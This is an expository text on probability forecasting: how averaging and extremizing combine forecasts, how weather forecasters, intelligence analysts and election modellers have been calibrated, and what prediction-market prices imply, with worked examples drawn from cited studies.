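The advantage of a bag of chips is that every case has a correct probability. If a person says 75% after seeing eight red chips and four blue ones, we can say she is too moderate without finding out which bag it was. We can't check a forecaster who gives a 75% chance to a ceasefire this way. Edwards wrote that it is almost impossible to determine the correct probabilities in a real setting, or to ensure that different people have the same information about it. He wanted to invent a complicated artificial world with known probabilities and train people until they were experts on it, which he admitted would be slow and expensive.

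The bag experiments leave out most of the work of forecasting, because participants are told what the possibilities are, which facts bear on them and how reliable those facts are. Someone forecasting a ceasefire has to find all this out, including which reports repeat one another. A habit of discounting repeated evidence could help her, even though it would make her look conservative with the chips.

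It is also hard to predict whether people do better or worse in a laboratory than at work. *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives reasons for expecting either. Low stakes may improve judgment by reducing stress or harm it by reducing motivation. A clearly described task removes distractions but may also remove useful context, such as what other people are choosing.

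Practice is another difference. The students in Edwards's simplest task never found out which bag was the right one, so they couldn't discover that they were too cautious. Augenblick and colleagues' participants made smaller errors in both directions as they gained experience with the task. Weather forecasters see the outcome within a day or so and are usually well calibrated, while the foreign-policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years were generally overconfident. We can learn which of these groups a particular forecaster resembles from a record of her past forecasts, but not from experiments with bags of chips.

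## Forecasting tournaments and the averaging of opinions

Forecasting tournaments produce many such records. From 2011, IARPA, the research branch of the US intelligence community, sponsored four years of tournaments on geopolitical questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. Thousands of people took part through the Good Judgment Project. Each year the project called its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year.

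The obvious way to combine many forecasts of the same event into one credence is to average them. Averaging looks moderate because the average always lies between the highest and lowest forecasts. The method has a good record, but the average is often too moderate.

### What averaging achieves

Suppose three people put the chance of a ceasefire at 60%, 70% and 95%, which gives an average of 75%. If the ceasefire happens, their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025, with a mean of 0.084, while the average forecast scores 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, their mean score is 0.584 and the average forecast scores 0.5625. The average forecast is better by about 0.022 either way. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, use the general rule behind this:

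squared error of the average forecast = mean squared error of the forecasters − variance of their forecasts

The variance can't be negative, so under the Brier score the average forecast always does at least as well as the forecasters do on average. It may still do worse than the best of them. If the ceasefire happens, the person who said 95% easily beats the average forecast, but nobody could have known beforehand that she would.

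Averaging works because it cancels random errors. If 16 people each miss the right probability by about 12 points, in independent directions, their average typically misses it by about 3. Averaging doesn't cancel an error they all share, such as believing the same false report. In 1989 the forecasting researcher Robert Clemen reviewed a wide range of studies and called the results in favour of combining predictions "virtually unanimous" (quoted in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*).

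In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues measured how averaging affected the Good Judgment forecasts. Among untrained people working alone, 30 days before each question closed, averaging improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise. It also worsened the score by 0.02 by adding bias and losing some of the individual forecasters' information. The net gain of 0.05 is large, but a better method could have kept more of the 0.07.

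### Two reasons why the average is too moderate

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that averaged forecasts tend to be too moderate because of noise near the ends of the probability scale and because each forecaster has information that others lack.

Noise matters because a forecast that should be 97% can be too low by much more than it can be too high. Suppose two people see the same evidence, which supports odds of 32:1, or 97%. One overestimates its strength by two bits and says 99.2%, and the other underestimates it by two bits and says 88.9%. Their errors are equally large in log odds, but the average of their probabilities is 94%. If each were off by four bits, they would say 99.8% and 66.7%, and the average would be 83%.

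The median of a large group avoids this distortion, because it depends only on how many people are above and below a figure. Averaging the log odds avoids it too, at least if the errors are symmetrical on that scale, and gives 97% in both examples. But with more than two possibilities, the results have to be scaled up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on a discussion forum, imagines three experts and three possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. Each expert gives 50% to a different possibility and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds gives each possibility about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%.

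Neither the median nor the average of the log odds accounts for information that forecasters haven't shared. A sensible forecaster who has seen only part of the evidence stays fairly moderate to allow for the rest, and others who have seen the rest may stay moderate because they haven't seen her part. Each of them is right to be cautious, but someone who hears from all of them has less reason to be. If ten people start at 50% and each moves to 60% after seeing a different, independent piece of evidence, the evidence together supports 98%.

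How forecasts should be combined depends heavily on how much their evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The credence that it is the two-headed coin should be 2/3, because heads is twice as likely with that coin. If two people say 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the combined credence should stay at 2/3, but if they saw different flips of the coin, it should rise to 4/5.

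We can extend the example to two people who have each seen two heads. Both say 80%, so the average is always 80%, but the right answer depends on which flips they saw.

| What the two people saw | Different heads seen | Odds | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two flips | 2 | 4:1 | 80% |
| One flip in common and one each | 3 | 8:1 | 89% |
| Four different flips | 4 | 16:1 | 94% |

Which of these answers is right can't be calculated from the two forecasts alone. Someone who wants to know whether 80% is too moderate has to ask the two people where they got their information.

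### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that when perfectly calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, a weighted average of their forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough.

Suppose half of the events being forecast happen. Two forecasters each have a source that is right 80% of the time, and the sources' errors are independent. Each forecaster says 80% when her source points to "yes" and 20% when it points to "no", so both are perfectly calibrated, but the average of their forecasts is not.

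| Average forecast | How often it occurs | Share of these events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34% | 94% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 20% | 34% | 6% |

Each forecaster alone has a Brier score of 0.16. Averaging their forecasts lowers the score to 0.131, and then replacing 80% with 94% and 20% with 6% lowers it to 0.118. Averaging therefore captures about two thirds of the possible improvement. The 50% forecasts need no correction because the two sources cancel each other out in those cases.

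In the general proof, each outcome counts as 1 or 0 and is multiplied by the forecast. For a calibrated forecaster, the average of these products equals the average of her squared forecasts, since the events she puts at 80%, for example, have an average outcome of 0.8. When two calibrated people's forecasts are averaged, the average product of the combined forecast and the outcome is therefore the mean of the two people's average squares. If the combined forecast were calibrated too, its own average square would equal that mean. But its average square is smaller whenever the two people differ, because the square of an average is then less than the average of the squares. On the whole, then, the combined forecast is too low when it is high and too high when it is low.

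Satopää and Ungar extended the theorem to forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth. They also pointed out that the median reduces variation in the same way, so it too fails to collect the forecasters' information.

The theorem applies to calibrated forecasters, but many real forecasters are overconfident. Suppose the two people in the example each say 94% when their sources justify only 80%, and 6% when their sources justify 20%. When they agree, their average is 94% or 6%, which is correct. Their overconfidence cancels the underconfidence that averaging causes, so making the average more extreme would make it overconfident.

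### Peers who split the difference

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with only two people. Someone learns that a peer, whose judgement she trusts as much as her own, has a different credence. On the equal weight view, she should give the peer's opinion as much weight as hers. According to the philosopher Weber, the standard interpretation is that the peers should split the difference, each adopting the arithmetic mean of the two credences.

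*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) lists several faults in this averaging rule. The result can depend on the order in which someone meets her peers. Someone at 20% who meets a peer at 40% and then one at 80% moves to 30% and then to 55%. In the opposite order, she moves to 50% and then to 45%. Two opinions can also never support each other under the rule, because the result can't be higher than both.

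They propose a rule called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If the two credences are p and q, both people should move to

pq ÷ (pq + (1−p)(1−q))

The peers multiply their odds. Two people at 80% each have odds of 4:1, so they both move to 16:1, or 94%, which is correct if they started at 50% and their evidence is independent. The person at 20% ends up at 40% whichever peer she meets first.

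Under Upco, someone can become more confident after hearing from a less confident peer. The researchers call this kind of mutual support synergy. For example, suppose two professional chicken sexers look at the same chick, and one is 70% confident that it is male while the other is 90% confident. Under Upco, both move to 95%, because each one's opinion gives the other more evidence that the chick is male, even though the two opinions differ.

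Whether 95% is right depends on why the two people differ. If they are responding to different features of the chick without knowing it, each has evidence the other lacks. If they are responding to the same features and one has misjudged them, the difference is noise, and something near 80% is more sensible. Much of the philosophical debate assumes that peers have the same evidence, whereas Easwaran and colleagues assume that their evidence probably differs. The two rules therefore apply to different cases, and a person who meets a peer needs to find out which case they are in.

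*Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg 2024) builds on Franz Dietrich's result that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco only as a rule of thumb, and it goes wrong when people share background knowledge. Suppose two people know that it rains on 10% of days in some city and nothing else about tomorrow's weather there. Both say 10%, and Upco moves them to 1.2%, even though neither has learned anything. The simple version of the rule treats 50% as the credence of someone with no information, so it counts the city's base rate twice. The researchers give a modified version for people with common background knowledge.

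### Extremizing and the factor of √3

Someone who combines forecasts from a large group seldom knows how much their evidence overlaps. A common compromise is to average the log odds and multiply the result by a fixed factor d:

extremized log odds = d × average log odds

A factor of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and a larger factor moves it away from 50%. For the two people at 80%, whose average is 2 bits, a factor of 2 gives 4 bits, or 94%. The right factor is the number of forecasters if everyone starts at 50% and has independent evidence, and 1 if they all have the same evidence and judge it well. The formula is the same for forecasts from people, statistical models or language models.

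Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar studied the range between these cases in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2014). In their model, each forecaster sees part of a common pool of information, and the parts may overlap. The most likely value of the right extremizing factor is higher when the group has more information in total and when its members' information is more diverse. They found that some extremizing is more likely to help than to harm unless all the forecasts are the same. They averaged the forecasts on a scale very similar to log odds and assumed a starting point of 50%.

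Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that would work reasonably well however the information was distributed. They imagined an opponent who knows the method of combining forecasts and chooses what each expert knows to make the method do as badly as possible. Against this opponent, the factor should approach √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. A factor of √3 would move a large group's average forecast of 80% to 92%.

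No method could succeed if the opponent had a completely free choice. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, shows one result to each expert, and asks whether the results match. Each expert can only say 50%. The two results together determine the answer, but no formula could recover it from two forecasts of 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that information has diminishing returns, so a new piece is worth less to people who already know a lot. They also assume that whoever combines the forecasts knows the experts' common starting point.

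A method of combining forecasts can be judged by how much of the benefit of full information it is sure to capture. That benefit is the reduction in squared error from knowing everything the experts know rather than only the starting point. With five experts, picking one forecast at random is sure to capture 20% of the benefit, taking the average captures 34%, and extremizing the average captures 41%. These guarantees are low because they cover the worst case, and typical results could be much better.

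The proof covers only averages of estimated quantities, so people who apply √3 to log odds go beyond it. The factor is also a compromise between cases where all the experts know the same thing, which call for no extremizing, and cases where a large group has independent information, which call for much more than √3 provides.

### Extremizing from the base rate

The formula above treats 50% as the neutral point, but a forecast's resolution depends on its distance from the base rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines extremizing as moving further from the base rate. Its example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days.

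Suppose two forecasters in Phoenix have independent evidence and both put the chance of rain at 30%. The base rate gives odds of 1:9 and their forecasts give odds of 3:7, so each has evidence that multiplies the odds by 27/7, or about 3.9. Applying both pieces of evidence to the base rate gives odds of about 1.65:1, or 62%. Together the forecasters have good reason to expect rain, even though neither alone thinks it likely.

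The average of 30% is too low because it counts the base rate twice. Each forecaster has already allowed for the fact that rain is rare in Phoenix, and someone who combines their evidence should allow for it only once. The corrected formula does this, where b is the log odds of the base rate:

extremized log odds = b + d × (average log odds − b)

When the base rate is 50%, b is 0 and this formula is the same as the earlier one. In Phoenix, the two formulas move the forecast in opposite directions.

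| Reference point | Two forecasts of 30%, with d = √3 | Two forecasts of 30%, with d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Base rate of 10% | 54% | 62% |

Extremizing away from 50% therefore produces a forecast that rain is less likely than either forecaster thought, despite good evidence of rain. This correction matters most for rare events, including many of the disasters people most want to forecast.

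The average can also be too extreme. Suppose one forecaster in Phoenix says 2% and another says 50%, again with independent evidence. The first forecaster's evidence divides the odds by about 5.4, and the second's multiplies them by 9. Together they move the odds from 1:9 to about 1:5.4, a probability of 16%. The average of the two forecasts is 26%, which is too far from the base rate and should be moved back toward it.

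Shared information reduces the need for extremizing and can even call for the opposite adjustment, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing. They combine forecasts with Bayesian ensembles, formulas for working out what information each forecast reveals and then applying Bayes' theorem to all of it. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, they tested the method on forecasts of loan defaults and defective used cars. The forecasts came from several statistical and machine-learning models, which often pick up the same features of the data.

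A later version of the work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, covers several public data sets. The ensemble made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. A rule that always extremizes would have moved the average in the opposite direction in those cases. They were much more common when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it, as in the example of 2% and 50%, so this kind of disagreement is a useful warning against extremizing.

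### Tests on real questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested extremizing on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. Their method adjusts the average log odds with a single factor, and it beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

The obvious objection is that they chose the factor after seeing the outcomes. Some factor would have improved any group's forecasts in hindsight, unless they were already perfectly calibrated, but it may not work on the next set of questions. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) make this criticism of extremizing methods in general, including the one Satopää had helped develop.

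Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, had the same doubt and tried to answer it with a factor that nobody had fitted to the data. He took 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, and used Neyman and Roughgarden's formula, which gives a factor close to √3 for large groups. Every method in the table except the constant forecast in the last row gives more weight to recent forecasts.

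| Method | Brier score | Log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Average log odds, extremized from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Average log odds, extremized from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Average log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| 36% for every question | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The 36% is the share of the questions whose answer was "yes". Moving the reference point from 50% to 36% improved the Brier score as much as extremizing from 50% had. Sevilla also searched for the factor that would have given the best log score when extremizing from 50%, and found 1.55. This factor did no better than the theoretical one under the Brier score and hardly any better under the log score. Overfitting therefore can't explain the whole benefit of extremizing on these questions.

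The best result in the table relies on some hindsight, because Sevilla could calculate the 36% only after the questions had closed. He found some evidence that the rate was fairly stable over time, which would allow a forecaster to estimate it from earlier questions. However, a single rate for every question on the site is crude. One reader suggested using an earlier forecast for the same question as the reference point. He also suggested asking well-calibrated people who know little about the subject, and extremizing the experts' forecasts away from theirs.

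Extremizing also helped less than using fresh forecasts. When Sevilla gave old and new forecasts equal weight, the average probability's score worsened from 0.122 to 0.138. That difference of 0.016 is about three times the improvement from extremizing from 50%.

A good factor can stop working when the forecasters change. By Metaculus's measure, its users were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only about 4% underconfident over the next two years. A factor fitted to the earlier questions would have been too large for the later ones. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from evidence about forecasts, with the theory only as a guide. He also suspects it should be smaller when forecasts are close together, because people who agree closely may have seen the same information.

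The Good Judgment data support the idea that shared information matters. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested a Bayesian method that is meant to separate noise from differences in information, and that usually extremizes. For people who worked alone, it improved accuracy more than any simple average did. It matched the best average with five forecasts, and gained more than the averages as the group grew. But when almost everyone in a group of ten came from the same team, it did worse than averaging the forecasts on a scale similar to log odds. Team members had already discussed the questions, so their remaining disagreements were mostly noise, and the method treated some of this noise as information.

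They also found that the individual forecasts, not just their averages, were too close to 50%, particularly long before the outcome. The researchers had worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. In this setting, extremizing from 50% corrected both the forecasters' existing bias and the bias that averaging introduced.

### The cost of rounding

Some people accept that forecasts contain information but doubt that the difference between 60% and 65% means anything. They think a few broad categories are enough and that exact figures only give a false impression of precision.

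In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, rounded them into groups that matched common verbal expressions of probability, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss of accuracy didn't depend on extreme forecasts, on questions about the near future or on the choice of scoring rule.

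When a calibrated forecaster rounds a forecast, her expected Brier score worsens by the square of the gap between the exact and rounded forecasts. Suppose her forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and she rounds each to the middle of its category.

| Number of equal categories | Average increase in the Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.009 |
| 7 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

Rounding forecasts to only "likely" and "unlikely" worsens the score considerably. Rounding to three categories loses almost as much as the 0.010 that Sevilla gained by extremizing from the base rate, while rounding to seven loses much less. These figures assume that the forecaster's exact numbers are right. If those numbers are very noisy, rounding removes some of the noise along with the information, so it worsens the score less.

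The Brier score also makes rounding near the ends of the scale look fairly harmless. With seven equal categories, a forecast of 2% becomes about 7%, which raises the expected Brier score by 0.003, roughly the same as rounding 45% to 50%. Under the log score, rounding 2% to 7% raises the expected penalty about five times as much as rounding 45% to 50%. The difference can matter in practice. An insurer that set premiums for a 7% risk when the true risk was 2% would charge more than three times what the risk warranted.

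## The records of weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and election modellers

Tournament organizers score every forecast, but most people who forecast for a living get much less feedback. Weather forecasters are an exception, because they find out within a day or so whether it rained. Intelligence analysts may wait months for an outcome, and their agencies rarely score their forecasts. People who model American presidential elections get one result every four years. The fewer outcomes there are, the harder it is to tell whether a profession's forecasts are too moderate or too extreme.

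### Rain forecasts

The rain forecasters whom Brier checked in 1950 were overconfident, but later forecasters did better. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rained about 70% of the time when forecasters gave it a 70% chance.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) covers almost 13 million rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service and two companies made between November 2008 and October 2010. In the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service gave an average chance of 20.1% for the next day, and it rained 21.8% of the time. For three days ahead, its average forecast was 16.8%, although rain was just as common. The Weather Service's website doesn't display a 0% chance and seldom displays 10%, and the researchers treated every blank as 0%, which may explain part of the gap.

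An average can look right even if the individual forecasts are badly calibrated. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts that the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, made for 42 American locations between 2004 and 2006. Its short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But its most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, and it rained only 5.5% of the time when the channel gave that forecast. The odds should have been about 1:17 instead of 1:4.

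The researchers suspected the software. The channel's forecasters set the probability only indirectly, by changing a description such as "partly cloudy". A program then adjusted the numbers as little as possible to fit the new description. Any chance below 30% counted as dry, so the program apparently treated 5% and 20% as much the same.

The Weather Channel also avoided 50%. Of its 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 95 gave a 50% chance of rain and 4,082 gave 60%. Humans rarely edited the computer's figures at that range. Forecasters can rarely justify a 60% chance of rain so far ahead, and the eight-day forecasts scored worse than always forecasting the base rate would have. For every chance stated in the nine-day forecasts, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time. Replacing 60% with 50% would therefore have reduced the error, but replacing it with the base rate of 21% would have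 reduced it more.

The gap at 50% also had an odd effect on later forecasts. In Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *TWC Southeast* (2011), a table of the channel's results for the south-eastern United States, it rained 66% of the time after a 50% forecast but only 48% of the time after a 60% forecast. The long-range forecasts probably explain this, because it rained only 39% of the time after a 60% forecast made eight days ahead. Daily outcomes evidently don't improve forecasts unless someone compares the two and changes the procedure.

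### Canadian analysts and NATO officials

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts in a Canadian government unit that assesses foreign developments made these forecasts between 2005 and 2011. One analyst, for example, gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. The analysts recorded these probabilities in internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished ones.

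They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Murphy's formula divides their Brier score as follows:

0.074 = 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty)

The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (resolution divided by uncertainty), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study.

Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence. On average, the analysts expressed about 8 percentage points less confidence than their record justified. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy makers, whereas people in quizzes usually become overconfident when the questions get harder. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%. Their forecasts were usually on the correct side of 50%, but too close to it.

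Mandel and Barnes tried extremizing the forecasts by moving them away from 50%. Multiplying the log odds by 2.2 worked best, and reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and frequencies from 12.7 points to 4.2. This leaves resolution unchanged, so the Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060. They also tested a simpler correction that used only the points on the analysts' own scale. It changed 60% to 75%, 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, and reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Changing 90% to 100% is reckless, because under the log score a single failure at 100% would outweigh the gains from all the other corrections.

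The researchers fitted the factor of 2.2 to outcomes they had already seen, and they warned other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records. They also pointed out that policy makers may already read a cautious analyst's "75%" as something stronger. Policy makers who do this would correct the number a second time if the agency had already corrected it without telling them.

In Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, Mandel and Barnes called the underconfidence unsurprising, since it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It found very good calibration and resolution, again with some underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that these results were mainly due to easy topics.

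Officials who answer from memory do far worse. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% throughout. Some participants, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. They averaged 0.274, which was better than the 0.291 averaged by the other participants but still worse than 0.25.

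The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had to defend their forecasts to a manager. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions on many subjects, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the questions were about present facts, and as with other quizzes, surprising answers may have made the officials look worse. But they were also overconfident on the questions about the future.

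Hamilton College's *Confronting the fog of war* reports Friedman's advice to start from 50% rather than from 0% or 100%. Following this advice would have helped most of the officials he surveyed, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts worse. The officials also accepted false statements more readily than they rejected true ones, so 50% wasn't quite the right point for them to move towards.

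### The bin Laden estimates

In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe the estimates he heard. The leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Most people put it at about 80%, and a few put it as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that these probabilities "disguised uncertainty" and, by this account, concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

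Obama may not have meant 50% literally. In the television interview quoted by WUSF (2014), he called it "a 55-45 situation" and said that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. *The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, rejects the idea that Obama had settled on a probability of 50%. He may have meant that he had to decide without knowing, much as survey respondents say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

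Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that someone who finds several estimates equally plausible should act on their average. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser think it should count for less. Without it, the average is 78%. Averaging the log odds of all four estimates gives 75%. There is little reason to extremize any of these figures, because the advisers probably knew the same basic evidence; as Morell said, "We are all looking at the same things."

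Friedman and Zeckhauser want caution to affect how a president weighs the outcomes, but not to change the probabilities. Caution would lower the estimate that bin Laden was in the compound, because a failed raid would have been a disaster, but it would raise an estimate of the risk of a terrorist attack, because missing one would be a disaster. They also want analysts to say how much more information could change an estimate. Obama had a reason to wait if another month of surveillance could easily have changed the estimate from 69% to 30% or 95%. If the estimate would probably have stayed at about 69%, waiting would only have given bin Laden more time to leave.

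Bin Laden was there, but that is only weak evidence that the team leader's estimate of 95% was better than one of 50%. His presence was 1.9 times as likely on the higher estimate, which amounts to less than one bit of evidence.

### Clinton's chances in 2016

The final forecasts of the 2016 presidential election differed widely. The website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance, the *New York Times* 85%, the *Huffington Post* 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium more than 99%. She lost to Donald Trump. The table shows the penalty for each forecast, with a 50% forecast for comparison.

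| Chance given to Clinton | Brier loss | Log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 71% | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| 85% | 0.72 | 1.90 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

The 50% forecast in the first row gets the best score, but someone who had ignored every poll and given Clinton no chance would have scored better. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, according to Issues in Science and Technology. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance, and events with that probability are common, so his victory was a mild surprise. It was 1.7 times as likely under a 50% forecast for Clinton as under a 71% forecast, which is only weak evidence that the 50% forecast was better.

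The same result was much stronger evidence against the most confident forecasts. FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71% chance of winning, so her loss was 29 times as likely under its forecast as under one that gave her 99%. Had she won, that result would have been only 1.4 times as likely under the 99% forecast as under FiveThirtyEight's. A forecaster who claims near-certainty therefore loses far more credit for being wrong than they gain for being right.

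Forecasters who saw similar polls could disagree this much because they made different assumptions about how the polls might be wrong. Suppose a candidate leads by three points in each of three states and needs to win only one of them. The polls are typically off by four points, so she has a 23% chance of losing any one state. If the errors in the three states are independent, she has a 1% chance of losing all three and a 99% chance of winning the election. If the polls are off by the same amount everywhere, she loses all three whenever she loses one, and her chance of winning is 77%. A forecast of 99% is therefore justified only if the errors are independent, and they seldom are, because pollsters tend to miss the same kinds of voter in every state.

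Overconfident forecasts can also affect voters. In experiments, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (*Projecting Confidence*, 2021) found that probabilistic forecasts made people more certain about who would win, confused many of them and reduced turnout. The forecaster who had given Clinton a 98% chance of winning later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the public was "at best a disservice".

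### The near-even race of 2024

In late August 2024, Kamala Harris was polling at about 51.5% of the two-party vote. *whats gonna happen between now and november 5* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compares her lead with past shifts in the polls. Over the last 70 days of the campaign, the polls moved by about 3 points in 1988 and about 9 points in 1976. A credence near 50% that she would win was reasonable for someone who thought a shift of either size could happen again.

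Another post there, *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), gives a test that doesn't depend on who wins. A forecast should rarely swing from 90% to 10%. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning. If the forecast later falls to 10%, the candidate will lose nine times out of ten. The probability of such a fall, multiplied by 0.9, can't exceed the original 10% chance of losing, so the fall can't have more than about an 11% chance. A modeller whose forecasts regularly swing this far is overconfident early in the race.

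The main statistical models still gave both candidates close to an even chance on the eve of the election. Trump then won all seven swing states. That result is consistent with forecasts near 50%, because an even chance of winning doesn't imply a close result. If the seven states had been independent coin tosses, the probability that one candidate or the other would win them all would have been only 1.6%. But the states shared polling errors, so a sweep was always quite likely, though nobody knew which candidate would get it.

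The polls themselves showed signs of herding, which happens when pollsters adjust or withhold unusual results so that their numbers resemble everyone else's. Shortly before the election, the modeller Nate Silver counted 249 recent swing-state polls and found that 193 of them (78%) had the candidates within 2.5 points of each other. Even if a state were exactly tied, a random sample of 800 voters would show a gap that small only a little over half of the time, so chance alone can't plausibly explain so many near-ties.

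The polls may have agreed for an honest reason, since many pollsters weighted their samples by how people said they had voted in 2020, which reduces the variation between polls. Whatever its cause, the agreement made the polls look more precise than they were. Pollsters may copy the ties that others have published because an unusual result would embarrass them if it turned out to be wrong. If enough of them do this, new polls add little information, and an error in the early ones can last until election day.

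### How many elections it takes to judge a forecaster

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose a forecaster names the winner 75% of the time, while a pundit tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind, and otherwise they are level. She needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. If she is right only 55% of the time, she needs 2,236 years.

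Scoring the probabilities tells forecasters apart faster if their forecasts are far apart. In another of their examples, the favourite has an 89% chance in every election and one forecaster knows this. She needs seven elections for a 95% chance of a better Brier score than a rival who always says 50%. Against a rival who always says 85%, she needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years, so election results alone can't in practice show whether 85% or 89% was the better number.

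It might seem that the 50 states would provide 50 results at a time. They would if forecasting errors in different states were independent, but those errors are correlated. If there are N states, and the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ, a simplified formula of theirs implies that one election is worth

N ÷ (1 + (N−1)ρ)

independent results. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.3, it is worth about three. Adding counties or precincts would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of places with that correlation would be worth only 3.3 independent results.

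Grimmer and colleagues also simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model to see how long it would take to show that the model was better than its rivals if its probabilities were exactly right. Using Brier scores for the state forecasts, they found that it would take 84 years to show that it was better than the *Economist*'s model. It would take longer in reality, because polling methods, parties and voters would all change in the meantime.

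These long waits apply to fairly similar forecasts. A modeller who says 99% can lose most of her credibility in one night, as the 2016 US election showed. For more moderate forecasts, people have to judge the modeller's assumptions, such as how large a shared polling error she allows for.

### Prices in prediction markets

Prediction markets provide far more settled questions to study than elections do. On sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Many people therefore read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this reading on 353 million trades across the two sites. For each type of question and each period before the outcome, he estimated the extremizing factor that would have made prices match the outcomes. A factor below 1 means that prices were too extreme.

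The next table uses his factors for Kalshi to show how often an event should happen if its contract costs 70 cents. (It ignores any general tilt towards "yes" or "no".)

| Subject | Less than an hour before | One to two days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 76% |

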